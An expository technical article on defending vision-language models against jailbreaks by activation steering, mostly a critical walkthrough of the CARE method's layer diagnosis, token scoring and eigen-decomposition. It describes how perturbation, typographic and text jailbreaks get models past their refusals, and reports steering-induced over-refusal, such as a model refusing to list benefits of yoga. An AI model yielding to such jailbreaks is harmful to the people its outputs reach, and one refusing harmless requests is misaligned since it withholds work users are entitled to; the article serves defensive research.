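# Activation steering for safety in vision-language models by projection onto learned safety subspaces

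## Vision-language models, their activations and attacks on them

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and writes text. It usually consists of an image encoder, which turns a picture into lists of numbers, joined to a language model, called the language backbone. Developers train these systems to refuse harmful requests, but an attacker can often get an answer anyway by manipulating the picture or the wording. An input designed to do this is called a jailbreak attack.

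Developers can retrain a model on such attacks, but this takes a lot of computing and can weaken the model's ordinary abilities. They can also run extra checks on each question or answer, which slows the system down. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, timed one such checker, JailGuard, at about 1,558 milliseconds per token of output on the model MiniGPT-4, compared with 173 milliseconds with no defence. Activation steering instead leaves the model's weights unchanged and alters the intermediate numbers that the model computes as it runs, which adds almost no time. Some steering methods learn from example inputs which directions among those numbers are associated with harmful requests or with refusals, then use projection, a linear operation, to remove or protect those directions. Fu, Lou and colleagues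 (2026) introduced one of these methods, CARE, in *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models via Causal Discovery*.

### How an image reaches the language backbone

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about as long as a word or part of one. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, and computes on these vectors. The model can also process an image once the image has been converted into vectors of the same length.

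LLaVA, an open model used in many steering experiments, connects its image encoder to its language backbone with a small adapter. In the original version, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the adapter is a trained matrix W that converts the encoder's image features Z into visual tokens H = W·Z, each as wide as a word vector. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes how a LLaVA model processes a picture. The software crops the picture to a square, resizes it and cuts it into 576 patches. The image encoder computes one vector for each patch, and a small adapter network maps these vectors into the backbone's input space. The backbone then reads the resulting 576 visual tokens, followed by the text tokens, as one sequence.

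Other models use the same design with different token counts. Qwen2.5-VL compresses its image features before passing them on (*Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, 2025), and Gemma 3 pools 4,096 patches into 256 visual tokens (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). In all of these models, the image can easily take up more of the sequence than the question. A defence that edits the backbone's vectors must therefore choose which tokens to learn from and which to change.

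### Activations, attention and feed-forward blocks

The backbone is a stack of layers, often around thirty. An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer computes for one token. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of one layer on token number i as two additions, leaving out some details:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

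xᵢ(next layer) = x̃ᵢ + FeedForward(x̃ᵢ)

For each token, the attention block gathers information from that token and those before it, so a visual token can influence the words that come after it. The feed-forward block then processes each token separately. Both blocks add their output to a running vector that passes from layer to layer, so an edit at a middle layer affects all later layers.

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last input token has access to the entire image and question. Many methods compute their steering directions from the activations at that token. The methods differ in where they intervene. CARE edits the output of the feed-forward blocks, whereas NullSteer, by Zhu and colleagues, edits the running vector.

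### Two kinds of image-based attack

A perturbation attack adds computed noise to an ordinary picture. The attacker uses the model's gradients to find small changes in pixel values that make a harmful answer more likely. Experiments usually use projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches for the noise in many small steps. Experimenters cap how much any pixel value may change, commonly at 16/255, 32/255 or 64/255 of the full brightness range, and also run the attack with no cap.

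A structure-based attack needs no such calculation. It puts the harmful request into the image, as written words or a depicted scene, and leaves the typed text looking fairly innocent, so the model has to read the image to learn what the request is.

Attackers can also jailbreak vision-language models through text. In *JailBreakV*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) paired images with text jailbreaks that work on text-only language models. Across ten vision-language models, these attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time on average, and it made little difference whether the image was blank, random noise, a photograph or a generated scene. A defence that only repairs the visual side would leave models open to these attacks.

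### Why an attached image can undo a refusal

The clearest evidence that adding an image can weaken a model's refusals comes from an experiment with harmless images. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) used VLSafe, a set of 1,110 malicious questions paired with harmless images that aren't needed to answer them. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe responses to 61.53% of the questions with their images, 56.87% with a blank image and 1.91% with text alone. For the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, the blank image led to more unsafe responses than the real ones, 38.51% against 31.80%. The gap was much narrower on a second set, made up of text jailbreaks, because those prompts had already weakened the model's refusals. There, LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate rose from 12.73% with text alone to 21.52% with images.

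They argue that this happens because developers train the vision and language parts separately, and the backbone learned to refuse from text. Attaching any image shifts the activations away from the region where that training is effective.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) report a result in *MM-SafetyBench* that does not fit this neatly. When they attached randomly chosen, unrelated pictures to harmful questions, LLaVA-1.5 still mostly refused, and attacks succeeded about 5.1% of the time on illegal activities and 2.3% on hate speech. Only pictures relevant to the question raised the rate sharply. They suspect that a relevant picture engages the link between vision and language, which developers usually train on data without refusals. The two teams used different questions and different judges, and the first counted only refusals as safe, so a rambling answer would count as unsafe there but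 possibly not in the other study. That alone cannot explain a jump from 1.91% to 56.87% under a single judge. Both accounts place the weakness in how the picture joins the backbone, but they differ on whether the picture's content matters, which affects whether a defence built to cancel a general image effect would work.

### Steering with a difference of means

The simplest form of activation steering uses a single direction, the steering vector. Researchers run the model on inputs that it refuses and on inputs that it answers, record the activations at a chosen layer, average each group and subtract:

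r = mean(refusing) − mean(complying)

During use they add a multiple of r to each activation h:

h′ = h + a·r

The number a sets the steering strength. Zhu and colleagues give this as the standard recipe for vision-language models. Arditi and colleagues used a similar method on text-only models, subtracting the mean activation for harmless prompts from the mean for harmful ones, with 128 training prompts in each group. The resulting vector made chat models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model refused to list three benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

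The yoga refusal is an instance of over-refusal, and it follows from the formula. Because the term a·r does not depend on h, every activation moves the same distance in the same direction, whether the input is a request for a poison or for a soup recipe. The distance between a harmful activation and a harmless one therefore stays the same. If the model refuses whenever an activation crosses some boundary, a push large enough to move the harmful activations across it will also move the harmless ones that were close to it. A smaller push avoids refusing those harmless inputs but lets some attacks through.

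Picking a better direction may not improve the trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal in language models and found that each had its own direction, but steering along these directions produced much the same trade-off. To do better, a method has to make the size or direction of the change depend on the input, and projection is one way to do that.

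### Variance, covariance and projection

If an activation had only two numbers, each input could be plotted as a dot on a sheet of paper, and a few hundred inputs would form a cloud. The mean is the centre of the cloud. The variance along a given line measures how widely the dots spread in that direction. It is the average squared distance from the centre, measured only along the line. A long, thin cloud has a large variance along its length and a small one across its width.

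The covariance matrix stores the spread in every direction at once. Subtract the mean from each of N activations, stack the results as the rows of a matrix X, and compute

C = (1/N) XᵀX

The variance along any unit vector u is uᵀCu. If a cloud of points has variance 5 along each axis and a covariance of 4 between the two, points far to the right also tend to be high up. The variance is then 9 along the rising diagonal and 1 along the falling diagonal, so the cloud is elongated along the rising diagonal, which the variances along the two axes don't show.

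The difference of means, r, depends only on the centres of two clouds of activations, so r = 0 whenever the centres coincide, even if the clouds have different shapes. CARE instead uses the clouds' covariances, which describe only their shapes. It applies generalised eigen-decomposition to look for directions along which malicious activations vary a great deal relative to benign ones.

Orthogonal projection splits a vector h into two parts at right angles to each other. For a direction u of length one, the part along u is u(uᵀh), called the projection of h onto u, and the remainder is h − u(uᵀh). For example, if u = (1, 1)/√2 and h = (3, 1), the projection is (2, 2) and the remainder is (1, −1). Projecting a second time changes nothing, so the matrix P = uuᵀ satisfies P² = P. A subspace is the set of all combinations of several directions. If those directions are the columns of a matrix U,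 the projection of h onto the subspace is UUᵀh and the remainder is (I − UUᵀ)h, where I is the identity matrix. These formulas give an orthogonal projection only if the columns of U have length one and are at right angles to each other.

A defence can use these tools to do three things to an activation. In a two-dimensional example, activations from harmless inputs lie on the horizontal axis, an attack moves the activation above that axis, and r = (−1, 1) is the direction of refusal.

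| Operation | Formula | Harmless input (3, 0) | Attack (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a vector | h + r | (2, 1) | (2, 3) |
| Removing a direction | h − u(uᵀh), u vertical | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Protecting a subspace | h + M·P·h | (3, 0) | (1, 4) |

In the last row, P keeps only the vertical component of h, and the learned matrix M turns each unit of that component into one push along r. The harmless input has no vertical component, so it gets no push. Removal also leaves the harmless input in place, and it brings the attack down to where the harmless inputs are. But removal doesn't push the attack towards refusal, so it relies on the model behaving well once the vertical component is gone.

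In real activations, harmless inputs never lie exactly in a small subspace, so removing directions deletes some useful information, and the protection of harmless inputs is slightly incomplete. Papers also define "safety subspace" differently. In CARE, it is what remains after the malicious directions are removed. In *SafeSteer* (Zeng, Liang and colleagues, 2025), it consists of directions that a safety instruction produces in the activations, and the method projects the steering vector, rather than the activation, onto it.

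### What the experiments measure

The main metric is the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of attacks that draw an answer judged harmful. The judge is usually another language model. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 for MM-SafetyBench, after three engineers had checked its verdicts against their own. Luo and colleagues used Llama Guard, a harmful-content classifier, and Fu and colleagues used HarmBench-Llama-2-13B. ASR depends heavily on the choice of questions and judge. On pictures that combine a generated scene with written words, LLaVA-1.5-7B has an ASR of 72.14% in MM-SafetyBench and 20.1% in JailBreakV, so defences can only be compared safely within one paper.

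A low ASR also does not prove that a model recognised the danger. In the MM-SafetyBench tests, some models had a low ASR because they misread the picture or gave irrelevant answers. The benchmark therefore also counts refusals, and no model tested combined few successful attacks with many refusals. A steering edit that makes a model misread images will also lower the ASR.

MM-SafetyBench contains 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios. Each comes with three pictures, which makes 5,040 pairs:

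- SD, a scene generated by the program Stable Diffusion
- TYPO, the key phrase as written words
- SD_TYPO, the scene with the words underneath

The 13 scenarios are not equally informative, and averaging over them mixes real jailbreaks with missing disclaimers. For illegal activity, LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of unsafe answers rises from 5.25% with text alone to 79.38% with TYPO images. For financial advice, the rate is already 92.16% with text alone, because the judge counts an answer as unsafe if it lacks a disclaimer and a risk warning.

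JailBreakV has 28,000 cases, but 20,000 of them are text jailbreaks with an image attached and only 8,000 are image-based attacks. Against LLaVA-1.5-7B, the attack success rate is about 60% or a little more for the first kind and between 6.5% and 20.1% for the second. A defence could therefore halve the overall rate without stopping any image-based attacks. Newer benchmarks are designed to make finer distinctions. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) labels each case by type of risk, by severity and by how well the text and the image each hide the intent.

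Researchers mostly build their own test images for perturbation attacks and use them in two settings. The jailbreak setting pairs the noisy image with harmful instructions. The toxicity setting pairs it with prompts that tend to elicit abusive language, and some papers report a toxicity score for this setting instead of an attack success rate (ASR).

Three benchmarks serve as proxies for general ability. MM-Vet uses open-ended questions to test skills such as recognition, reading text in images and mathematics, and GPT-4 scores each answer from 0 to 1. MMBench covers twenty abilities with single-choice questions, and ScienceQA tests reasoning on science questions. Fu and colleagues tested CARE on random samples of 200 MMBench items and 100 MM-Vet items, so a two-point change on MM-Vet equals the credit for two questions. It is unclear which dataset they used as the third benchmark, because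 some tables label it ScienceQA but their description and citation belong to a different dataset, on sequential question answering.

Over-refusal needs its own tests because ordinary benchmark questions rarely sound dangerous. XSTest contains safe instructions that an overcautious model may refuse, and OR-Bench-1k contains harder ones. Fu and colleagues found that their undefended model refused none of the questions from the three ability benchmarks but 15.09% of those in OR-Bench-1k. Researchers wrote both sets for text-only language models, so neither was designed to test whether a defence refuses harmless questions about alarming pictures.

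## CARE: choosing the layers and tokens to repair

CARE (Causal Analysis and Repair for Enhancing Safety) begins with a diagnosis stage, in which Fu and colleagues look for the layers of a vision-language model that most affect whether it answers harmful requests, and then the part of those layers that matters most. In the repair stage, they select tokens from example inputs, use generalised eigen-decomposition to learn a malicious subspace from the activations at those tokens, and remove that subspace from the activations as the model runs. They built CARE on two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-8B, and presented it at CVPR 2026.

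### Finding the layers

Fu and colleagues began the diagnosis by blocking, or switching off, different layers of the language backbone. They then ran attacks from two safety benchmarks and recorded how the ASR changed. The ASR rose most when they blocked layers 12–14 in Qwen2.5-VL and layers 16–18 in LLaVA-OneVision. Both groups lie near the middle of the backbone.

They then looked for the same layers in a second way, without switching anything off. They ran 500 JailBreakV attacks and 500 ordinary MM-Vet questions through each model, reduced the activations at each layer to fewer dimensions, and measured how far apart the two groups lay. They used three measures:

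- The silhouette coefficient compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean tighter, better separated groups.
- The class separation ratio measures how distinct the two groups are.
- The Mahalanobis distance measures the gap between groups in units of their spread, so a gap counts for more in a direction where the points vary little.

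In LLaVA-OneVision, all three measures began to climb around layer 16, peaked at layer 17 and then declined. For Qwen2.5-VL, the supplement to *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* reports the highest silhouette coefficient (0.357) and class separation ratio (1.383) at layer 13, and the highest Mahalanobis distance (51.8) at layer 12. These peaks fall within the groups of layers identified by blocking, but they are broad. The silhouette coefficients for layers 7 to 20 of Qwen2.5-VL span only about 0.1.

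JailBreakV's attacks and MM-Vet's ordinary questions differ in much more than harmfulness, which makes the agreement between the two methods weaker evidence. A layer that encoded only the style of the prompt would also separate the two sets of prompts. Ruling this out would require harmless requests written in the same jailbreak format.

A layer can also separate harmful from harmless inputs without having much influence on refusal. Karamat, Hassan and Chamon (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models*, found such layers in the image encoder of Qwen3-VL-4B. At layer 20, safe and unsafe images formed two groups with little overlap along the difference-of-means direction. But when all visual tokens were steered along that direction at layers 18–20, the model refused 80% to 84% of unsafe inputs, compared with 84% without steering. The same kind of steering at layers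 7–10 produced refusal rates ranging from 6% to 96%. CARE works on the language backbone rather than the image encoder, so its layers may behave differently, but measuring separation alone would not show whether they do.

### Feed-forward blocks against attention

After choosing the layers, Fu and colleagues tested which part of them mattered. They disabled the feed-forward blocks by letting the running vector pass through unchanged. They disabled attention only partly, by making every token attend equally to all the tokens available to it, so the model could not pick out the relevant ones. They then ran attacks from the physical harm scenario of MM-SafetyBench.

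Disabling the feed-forward blocks raised the ASR much more. The chart for Qwen2.5-VL, read in the order of its legend, gives these ranges across three kinds of picture and a text-only version:

| What Fu and colleagues disabled | ASR |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31–39% |
| Attention | 34–41% |
| Feed-forward blocks | 51–59% |
| The key layers as a whole | 53–65% |

Bypassing the feed-forward blocks therefore did nearly as much damage as blocking the whole layers. It also raised the ASR by at least 17 percentage points on every type of input, including text alone. So these layers support refusals in general, not just refusals of inputs with images.

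The comparison is uneven because bypassing a feed-forward block removes everything it contributes, whereas flattened attention still passes along an average of the earlier tokens. Attention may also be important even if disabling it has little effect, because later layers can compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, disabled attention layers one at a time in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. Later layers changed their output in response, and in the middle of the network these changes made up for about 70% of the loss. The same could happen when attention supports a refusal.

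Other experiments have found that refusals depend heavily on a few attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024), flattening a single head of Llama-2-7b-chat raised the average ASR from 4% to 64%. *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for vision-language models, where removing 64 heads raised the ASR significantly but barely lowered MM-Vet scores. Those experiments searched for the most important heads, while Fu and colleagues flattened all the attention in three layers, so their test could have missed important heads elsewhere in the backbone. The MM-Vet scores also show that the model could still do other things after the heads were removed. Fu and colleagues report no such check for their blocked models,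 so it is unclear whether they disabled something specific to safety or damaged the model more broadly.

Another argument for choosing the feed-forward blocks comes from a test on 200 MM-Vet questions. Feed-forward outputs differed a lot from question to question, while attention outputs were much more alike. Fu and colleagues infer that unsafe directions should be easier to isolate in the feed-forward blocks. But all 200 questions were harmless, so the test doesn't show that feed-forward outputs separate harmful inputs from harmless ones.

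### What blocking a layer measures

If blocking a layer makes more attacks succeed, the intact layer was helping the model to refuse. Fu and colleagues partly read their result this way, and describe layers 16 and 17 of LLaVA-OneVision as the place where safety mechanisms emerge. But they also say that the layers they found in Qwen2.5-VL contain "critical pathways mediating unsafe behaviors". Blocking a layer that mainly produced unsafe answers would lower the attack success rate (ASR), not raise it. They also report larger "ASR reductions" from blocking feed-forward blocks, but their charts show increases.

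CARE removes directions from the same layers that help the model refuse. If those directions carried the model's recognition of harm, removing them should make the model less safe, but the reported ASRs fall. This is compatible with the blocking result because blocking deletes everything a layer does, while projection deletes only some directions. One layer may hold both information that supports refusal and information that interferes with it. The blocking experiment shows that the layer matters, but not which of its directions are harmful, so the evidence for removing the malicious subspace has to come from tests of the repair.

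Fu and colleagues call their diagnosis causal mediation analysis, a method for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied it to gender bias in language models. Given the prompt "The nurse said that", their model gave "he" 0.14 times the probability of "she". Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. That change is the total effect of the replacement. To find how much of it passes through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt says "man". The resulting change in the ratio is the neuron's indirect effect. To measure the direct effect, they changed the word and held the neuron at its value for "nurse".

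Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, whom Fu and colleagues cite for the method, used three runs of the model. A clean run completes a fact correctly. A corrupted run adds noise to the subject of the sentence, so that the model tends to get the fact wrong. A third run keeps the noise but restores one activation to its clean value. The indirect effect of that activation is

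IE = P(correct answer with noise and one activation restored) − P(correct answer with noise)

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single activation at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of them. At the last token of the subject, the indirect effect peaked at 6.6 points for feed-forward blocks in the middle layers and 1.6 points for attention. These results are a precedent for CARE's focus on feed-forward blocks, though they concern the recall of facts.

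CARE's experiments disable a component, leave the input unchanged and count unsafe answers. They have no equivalent of the clean and corrupted inputs, and no restoration step. McGrath and colleagues explain that disabling a component measures its total effect on the output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes mediation analysis as compatible with both ablation and swapped activations, so CARE's use of ablation does not rule it out. However, CARE does not include a change in the input whose effect the layer is supposed to carry.

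A mediation test for image-based attacks could run the same harmful question with and without its picture, copy one layer's activation at the last token from the text-only run into the run with the picture, and count how many refusals return. This would identify the layers through which the picture weakens refusals. Blocking is also a causal experiment, since Fu and colleagues intervene in the model and observe the result, but it cannot distinguish those layers from others that simply help the model refuse. The smallest unit they test is an attention or feed-forward block within a group of layers, although they refer to identifying neurons in the abstract.

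### Checking the choice of layers

The more practical question is whether CARE works best in the layers that the diagnosis selects. Fu and colleagues applied it at different depths and averaged the ASR within three bands of layers:

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.8% (1–12) | 21.7% (16–24) | 23.8% (25–35) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 12.1% (1–9) | 11.5% (10–18) | 13.8% (19–26) |

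The middle band has the lowest ASR in both models, but by small margins: 0.6 percentage points below the early band for Qwen2.5-VL and 2.1 points below the late band for LLaVA-OneVision. Fu and colleagues give no margins of error for these averages, yet they write that the best layers "precisely coincide" with those they had located. The diagnosis selected three layers, while each middle band spans nine, so the averages don't show whether layers 16–18 did any better than layers 19–24. The undefended Qwen model had an ASR of at least 20% on every benchmark and noise attack in the main comparison, which suggests that applying CARE at all mattered much more than applying it in the middle.

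Even a large advantage would not prove that the diagnosis had found where the model stores safety. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this kind of inference on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a text-only language model. They chose the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Steering those heads with a difference of means worked much better than steering random heads. But when they optimised the edit for each set of heads, random heads often worked just as well. They suggest that the first comparison was skewed because they had used the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the steering vectors. CARE could have a similar problem, because its separation measures and its malicious subspace both depend on how benign and malicious activations differ. The subspace may therefore be easier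 to estimate in layers where the measures are high.

Evidence from other models is mixed on whether locating a behaviour helps in choosing which layers to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared the layers that matter for recalling facts with the layers where edits worked best. The two matched closely in the LLaDA model (correlation 0.98) but poorly in Dream (0.33). *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) studied vision-language models refusing under safety instructions and found that interventions had most of their effect in layers deeper than those CARE selects.

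Layer choice may matter more for general ability than for safety. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports that removing the layer-selection step from its steering method severely reduced general ability in Qwen models. Fu and colleagues report only the average ASR for the three bands, so these averages can't show whether repairing the middle layers preserves general ability better in CARE.

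### Scoring the image tokens

CARE learns a malicious subspace from the model's activations on example inputs. The malicious examples are jailbreak images from JailBreakV, adversarial samples from AdvBench, and pictures from FigStep, an attack that writes harmful instructions into images. All of these examples had led the model to give harmful answers. Fu and colleagues leave the JailBreakV images out of the later tests. The benign examples are photographs from COCO. Many of an image's tokens show only background, so CARE scores the tokens and keeps the highest-scoring eighth, which would be 72 of 576 visual tokens.

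The score for an image token depends on its similarity to the text tokens in the same input. CARE computes it in five steps:

1. Take the activation vᵢ of each image token and tⱼ of each text token, and compute the squared distance between them, Dᵢⱼ = ‖vᵢ − tⱼ‖².
2. Turn each distance into a similarity with a radial basis function kernel, Kᵢⱼ = exp(−Dᵢⱼ/(2σ² + ε)). Here σ = √(0.5 · median(D)), and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
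3. Centre the similarities by subtracting from each image token's row the average of that row.
4. Square the centred values in each row and add them up, which gives a raw score sᵢ.
5. Rescale the raw scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

With this σ, 2σ² equals the median squared distance. Identical activations have a similarity of 1, a pair at the median distance has a similarity of about 0.37, and a distant pair has one close to 0.

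Suppose activations are single numbers, with text tokens at 0 and 2 and image tokens A, B and C at 0, 1 and 3. The median of the six squared distances is 1, so each similarity is exp(−D).

| Image token | Squared distances | Similarities | After centring | Raw score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at 0 | 0 and 4 | 1.00 and 0.02 | 0.49 and −0.49 | 0.48 | 1 |
| B, at 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.37 and 0.37 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
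| C, at 3 | 9 and 1 | 0.00 and 0.37 | −0.18 and 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

B and C are equally close to their nearest text token, but B scores 0 because it is equally similar to both text tokens. The score measures how unevenly an image token's similarity is spread over the text, so an image token that closely resembled every word of a harmful request would score near zero.

The five steps treat harmful and harmless content alike. CARE applies the same formula to a photograph of a kitchen and a picture of a bomb recipe, and keeps an eighth of the tokens from each. The method compares malicious with benign examples only later, in the eigen-decomposition. Fu and colleagues describe the selected tokens as the ones most responsible for the jailbreak, and they show some images in which these tokens cover parts that look harmful. A stronger test would be to delete the selected tokens and check whether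 the attack fails more often than when the same number of tokens is deleted at random.

### Scoring the text tokens

For text, CARE compares the tokens of a prompt with one another. It computes the squared distance between every pair of text activations and applies the same kernel, which gives a square matrix of similarities, K. It then centres the matrix by computing K̃ = HKH, where H is the matrix that subtracts an average. This subtracts the row and column averages from each entry and adds back the average of the whole matrix. The last two steps are the same as for images. Fu and colleagues sort these examples into harmful and benign according to how the model responded.

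This version gives higher scores to tokens that are far from the others in the prompt. For example, text tokens at 0, 1 and 3 get final scores of 0.05, 0 and 1. In a short harmful request, the isolated token might be the name of a weapon, but it could equally be an unusual place name or a stray symbol, and the formula does not distinguish between them.

### Why the score is not mutual information

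Fu and colleagues call both scores mutual information. In information theory, the mutual information of two variables X and Y is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. Calculating it requires the probabilities of different combinations of values, which are normally estimated from many paired observations. CARE computes its score from the tokens of a single input, without using probabilities. The rescaling in the last step also gives the top token a score of about 1 whenever the raw scores differ appreciably, even if the picture has nothing to do with the text.

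In their supplement, Fu and colleagues justify the name by citing the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), an established kernel measure of dependence. HSIC takes paired observations, computes a separate kernel for each variable, and measures whether pairs that are similar in one variable also tend to be similar in the other. CARE computes a single kernel between image tokens and text tokens, which are not paired, so the guarantees of HSIC don't apply to CARE.

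According to the supplement, the image scores also stay the same if every text activation shifts by the same amount, but the example above contradicts this. Moving the text tokens from 0 and 2 to 1 and 3, with the image tokens left in place, changes the final scores of A, B and C from 1, 0 and 0.14 to 0, 1 and 1. If CARE kept only the top token, it would keep A before the shift, but A would score lowest afterwards. Liu, Shang and colleagues found that attaching an image shifts a backbone's activations, so the selection may depend partly on the general offset between image and text activations, which is unrelated to the content of either.

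## CARE: learning the malicious subspace by generalised eigen-decomposition

After selecting the highest-scoring tokens, CARE has malicious and benign activations for each layer it edits. Fu and colleagues process image and text tokens separately, so each layer has two malicious subspaces. The benign image activations come from COCO photographs, and the benign text activations come from attack prompts that failed to get a harmful answer.

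The image subspace therefore reflects how attack pictures differ from ordinary photographs, while the text subspace reflects how successful attacks differ from failed ones. Activations might vary much more along a direction that represents weapons in the attack pictures than in COCO, but they would probably vary along it in both sets of text, because failed attacks also ask about weapons. The source of the failed attacks is also unclear, since Fu and colleagues say that all their attack examples drew harmful answers.

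### From a ratio of variances to an eigenvalue problem

At each layer, CARE centres the benign activations on their own mean and the malicious ones on theirs, then computes a covariance matrix for each set, C_b and C_m. It looks for the direction u with the largest ratio of malicious to benign variance:

R(u) = (uᵀC_m u) / (uᵀC_b u)

Doubling the length of u multiplies both variances by four and leaves the ratio unchanged, so the length is a free choice. Fu and colleagues choose it so that uᵀC_b u = 1, which leaves only the malicious variance to maximise. To maximise it under this constraint, they introduce an extra number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

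L(u, λ) = uᵀC_m u − λ(uᵀC_b u − 1)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to u is zero. This gives 2C_m u − 2λC_b u = 0, or

C_m u = λ C_b u

This is a generalised eigenvalue equation because the right-hand side includes the matrix C_b, whereas an ordinary one would have only λu. Multiplying both sides by uᵀ and dividing by uᵀC_b u shows that λ equals the ratio R(u).

If activations have d dimensions, the equation has d solutions. The one with the largest λ is the direction with the highest ratio. Each later solution has the highest ratio among directions that are uncorrelated, in the benign data, with all the earlier ones. Fu and colleagues write every λ as the maximum over all directions, which is true only of the largest.

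A change of coordinates turns this into an ordinary eigenvalue problem. Let W = C_b^(−1/2), the inverse of the matrix square root of C_b. Multiplying the benign activations by W stretches or shrinks the space until they have variance 1 in every direction, a step called whitening. If u = Ww, then

R(u) = (wᵀ W C_m W w) / (wᵀw)

The best choices of w are now the ordinary eigenvectors of the symmetric matrix W C_m W. Fu and colleagues keep the 256 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and map them back to the original space:

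U = W[w₁, …, w₂₅₆]

The columns of U are CARE's malicious directions. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where an activation has 3,584 numbers, they span about 7% of the dimensions.

### What the eigenvalue measures

If λ = 1, malicious and benign activations vary equally along that direction. If λ = 4, the malicious variance is four times as large, so the malicious points spread about twice as far from their centre. If λ < 1, the benign activations vary more.

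*An Online Algorithm for Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (Golkar, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2022) interprets the same ratio in terms of signal and noise. Suppose each malicious activation is the sum of the ordinary variation found in benign activations (the noise) and a harmful signal uncorrelated with it. Then λ − 1 is the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise, so λ = 4 means the signal has three times the variance of the noise. This interpretation holds only if the benign examples contain the same ordinary variation as the malicious ones.

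CARE keeps a fixed number of directions, 256, and sets no minimum for λ. If only 20 directions had ratios well above 1, it would still keep the other 236, which would have little to do with the difference between the two sets. Fu and colleagues do not report the eigenvalues, so it's unclear how many of the 256 have a high ratio.

The columns of U also need not be at right angles, because mapping them back from the whitened space changes the angles between them. For example, suppose the benign variances along two axes are 1 and 2, with a covariance of −1, and the malicious variances are 4 and 6, with a covariance of −4. The solutions are (1, 0), with λ = 4, and (1, 1), with λ = 2, which are 45 degrees apart. *Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA* (de Oliveira, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes a closely related method with the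 same property, and therefore offers a slower version that forces the directions to be at right angles. CARE has no such step, which matters when it builds a projection from U.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose activations have only two dimensions, which are uncorrelated in both sets:

C_b = diag(4, 0.25),  C_m = diag(5, 1)

| Direction | Benign variance | Malicious variance | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
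| Axis 1 | 4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Axis 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |

Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard way to find the main directions of variation in a single data set, would rank axis 1 first for the malicious data, because the variance is 5 along axis 1 and 1 along axis 2. But the benign activations vary almost as much along axis 1. Removing it would delete about 94% of their total variance, and probably much of what the model needs to answer ordinary questions. Axis 2 has the higher ratio of malicious to benign variance, and removing it would delete only about 6% of the benign variance.

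Whitening gives the same result. Here W = diag(0.5, 2), so

W C_m W = diag(0.5 × 5 × 0.5, 2 × 1 × 2) = diag(1.25, 4)

The top eigenvector is w = (0, 1), which maps back to u = (0, 2). The benign variance of u is 2² × 0.25 = 1, as the constraint requires. But u has length 2, so the columns of U don't generally have length one.

### Earlier forms of the technique

Statisticians have used ratios like this since the 1930s. Fisher (1936), in *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems*, studied how to tell species of iris apart from four measurements of their flowers. As Fisher (1938) explained two years later in *The Statistical Utilization of Multiple Measurements*, the aim was to find the linear combination of measurements that best discriminates between chosen classes. For two classes with means μ₁ and μ₂ and an average within-class covariance C, Fisher's discriminant maximises

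(uᵀ(μ₁ − μ₂))² / (uᵀC u)

The numerator in Fisher's method is the squared gap between the two means. CARE uses the malicious variance instead, so it selects directions by difference in spread rather than difference in means.

Common spatial patterns, a method for analysing electrical signals from the brain, uses nearly the same calculation as CARE. Researchers might record a person imagining left-hand and then right-hand movements, and compute a covariance matrix across the electrodes for each task. The method finds weighted combinations of electrodes whose signal varies strongly during one task and weakly during the other. Its usual form divides by the sum of the two covariance matrices, which changes each eigenvalue from λ to λ/(1 + λ) but gives the same directions in the same order. Subtracting the mean makes little difference in this setting because researchers usually filter the signals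 first, which leaves their mean close to zero, unlike that of a language model's activations.

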